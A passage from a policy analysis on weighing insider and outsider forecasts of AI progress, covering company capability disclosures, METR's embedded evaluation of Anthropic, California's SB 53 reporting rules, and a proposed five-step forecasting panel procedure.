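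OpenAI also chose which measure to publish and when, although a record of many models leaves less room for selection than a single impressive score. Pachocki says the company picked the data set it relies on most. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also gained attention and a chance to set the standard for its rivals. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and such limits would hold back some companies more than others. Publishing also gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's willingness to do that is some evidence that it is sincere about safety, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate.

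### Rivals respond

Grossman and Milgrom's theory partly fits what happened next. Microsoft published its score, and commentators asked why Anthropic had not. One person Mowshowitz quotes strongly suspected that Anthropic had already given METR equivalent figures, which would have made its silence look like a choice. But Mowshowitz saw a possible innocent reason. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and securities law made new disclosures risky, perhaps until 14 December. As in Dye's model, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had something to hide or wasn't free to speak.

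Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, described this as "responding in kind". He also argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He would rather combine several measures, including capability tests, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Anthropic also has a stake in the choice of measure, but readers can check his argument about o3 and GPT-4.5 because it relies on numbers that OpenAI published.

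Published data can help sceptics as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam used these figures, which an insider's forecast alone would not have provided, to argue that progress on real work is slower than benchmarks suggest, and said that Anthropic had released too little detail for a similar analysis.

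### An evaluator inside the company

A company can also let an outside evaluator see evidence that it won't publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with wide uncertainty.

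This kind of access lets an evaluator test what insiders believe. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. An official who had heard only from the staff could have badly overestimated how much the model sped up the company. But the insiders were right that progress had sped up. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models, and that METR's own team had not expected it to be substantial. The finding is more convincing because it went against the evaluator's expectations.

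Readers still can't check most of METR's work, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible and would apply most strongly to the methods that work best.

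The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work. It depends on companies for access and for free use of their models, so it may have some reason to stay on good terms with them. But it has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and badly framed questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on private evidence, which helps readers see where they are taking its word.

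### From METR's report to a public forecast

The AI Futures Project changed in 2026 how much it relied on inside information. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that some respected company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than the project did, and said so both publicly and privately. The project gave these claims a little weight, but not much, because many other researchers disagreed.

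In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate, probably the one METR published five days earlier, that AI was already speeding up research at one company, probably Anthropic. If so, the forecast rests on a public conclusion drawn from private data, most of which METR's public report does not include.

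It was reasonable to give METR's estimate more weight than the researchers' claims, because METR had examined the company's data and stated a range of uncertainty. But if the official then consulted an Anthropic employee, METR and the AI Futures Project, all three might be relying on the same data from one company, in which case their agreement would add little to METR's report.

### What the law makes companies report

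California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their most powerful models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines give companies a reason not to lie, though a weak one for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

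The official would learn little about the test from these summaries. They cover risks, not benchmark scores, and California's public records law exempts them from release. They may also miss some models. The law requiring the summaries applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but IT之家 reported that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less. The law also counts computing power used for later training, so Kaplan's figure may not be directly comparable to the threshold. METR's *Notes* lists other rules on frontier developers in New York, Illinois and the European Union.

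SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. An employee who only wanted to tell the official that a model was about to pass a difficult test would probably not be protected.

| Route | What it reveals | Who learns it | How late |
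|---|---|---|---|
| Company publication | Whatever the company chooses | Everyone | Whenever the company chooses |
| SB 53 summary | The company's assessment of risks from internal use | California's emergency office | About three months, or on the company's schedule |
| Evaluator inside the company | Conclusions, with some evidence redacted | The evaluator first, then everyone | One to four months after training in Anthropic's case |
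| Evaluator's review of a company report | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims | Everyone | About three months in METR's May review |
| Whistleblower | A serious danger or a breach of the law | Authorities or senior staff | Whenever the employee comes forward |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR, the evaluator inside the company, published its report on 5 November. That delay is similar to the 2.5 months by which one estimate put insiders ahead of outsiders, so public reports may arrive too late to help with questions about the next few months. The official would do better to have an evaluator answer one narrow question quickly, such as whether the model passed the test.

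### A procedure for the panel

The official could combine these ideas in a five-step procedure. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but there is some evidence for parts of it.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. The outsiders forecast privately from a common file of public evidence. | Partly tested. Private first estimates are part of the IDEA protocol, which improved forecasts in a trial on the Great Barrier Reef. |
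| 2. E forecasts separately, then discloses the evidence and any stake. | Tested for stakes, with mixed results. The benefit of showing the evidence is only reasoned. |
| 3. An evaluator checks any evidence that E can't show the panel. | In use at AI companies, but untested as a way to improve forecasts. |
| 4. The outsiders discuss the evidence and revise their forecasts privately. | Partly tested. The same trial included this step, but other experiments show that people give advice too little weight. |
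| 5. The synthesiser publishes the aggregate with and without E, and explains the gap. | Only reasoned. |

The outsiders should forecast before hearing E's 0.80, so that the official can tell what they thought without it. E should forecast without seeing their forecasts, because E could use them to work out how much to exaggerate. E should also forecast before declaring a stake, given what happened in the coin-jar experiment.

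Suppose the outsiders begin at 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and E at 0.80. E's company won't let the panel see the results, but it allows an evaluator to confirm that the unreleased model passes the official's test. After a discussion, the outsiders revise their forecasts to 0.50, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60. The synthesiser thinks there is a 40% chance that E's remaining disagreement reflects real knowledge, and moves 40% of the way from the outsiders' new mean to E's forecast. The official then receives three numbers:

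| Aggregate | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Outsiders, public evidence only | 0.30 |
| Outsiders, after the evaluator's check | 0.55 |
| With E included | 0.65 |

Someone without E's stake has checked the evidence behind the first increase, of 0.25, so only the last 0.10 depends on trusting E. The synthesiser can trace the remaining disagreement between E and the outsiders to the chance of release in time. By the earlier formula, 0.30 + 0.70*r*, the outsiders put that chance at about 36%, while E puts it at 71%. The official should therefore ask someone close to the release decision rather than run more tests on the model.

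The evaluator's check also makes the decision easier. Without it, the programme was worthwhile only if there was more than a 40% chance that E was honest and fully informed. Now the forecast is above 0.50 even if the synthesiser ignores E. If the company had refused the check, the official would have had a forecast of 0.30 without E and a higher one that depended entirely on trusting E.

Readers could work out roughly what E had said from the published numbers, because E is the only insider on the panel. E's employer might object, and if the forecasts could move the company's share price, E would have more reason to exaggerate. Recruiting several insiders from different companies would make individual answers harder to identify. The official could also keep the numbers confidential until the outcome was known.

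If the official keeps aggregates both with and without insiders, comparing their Brier scores once the answers are known would eventually show whether insiders help. Suppose insiders improve the score by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. The official would then need about 35 independent questions to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.
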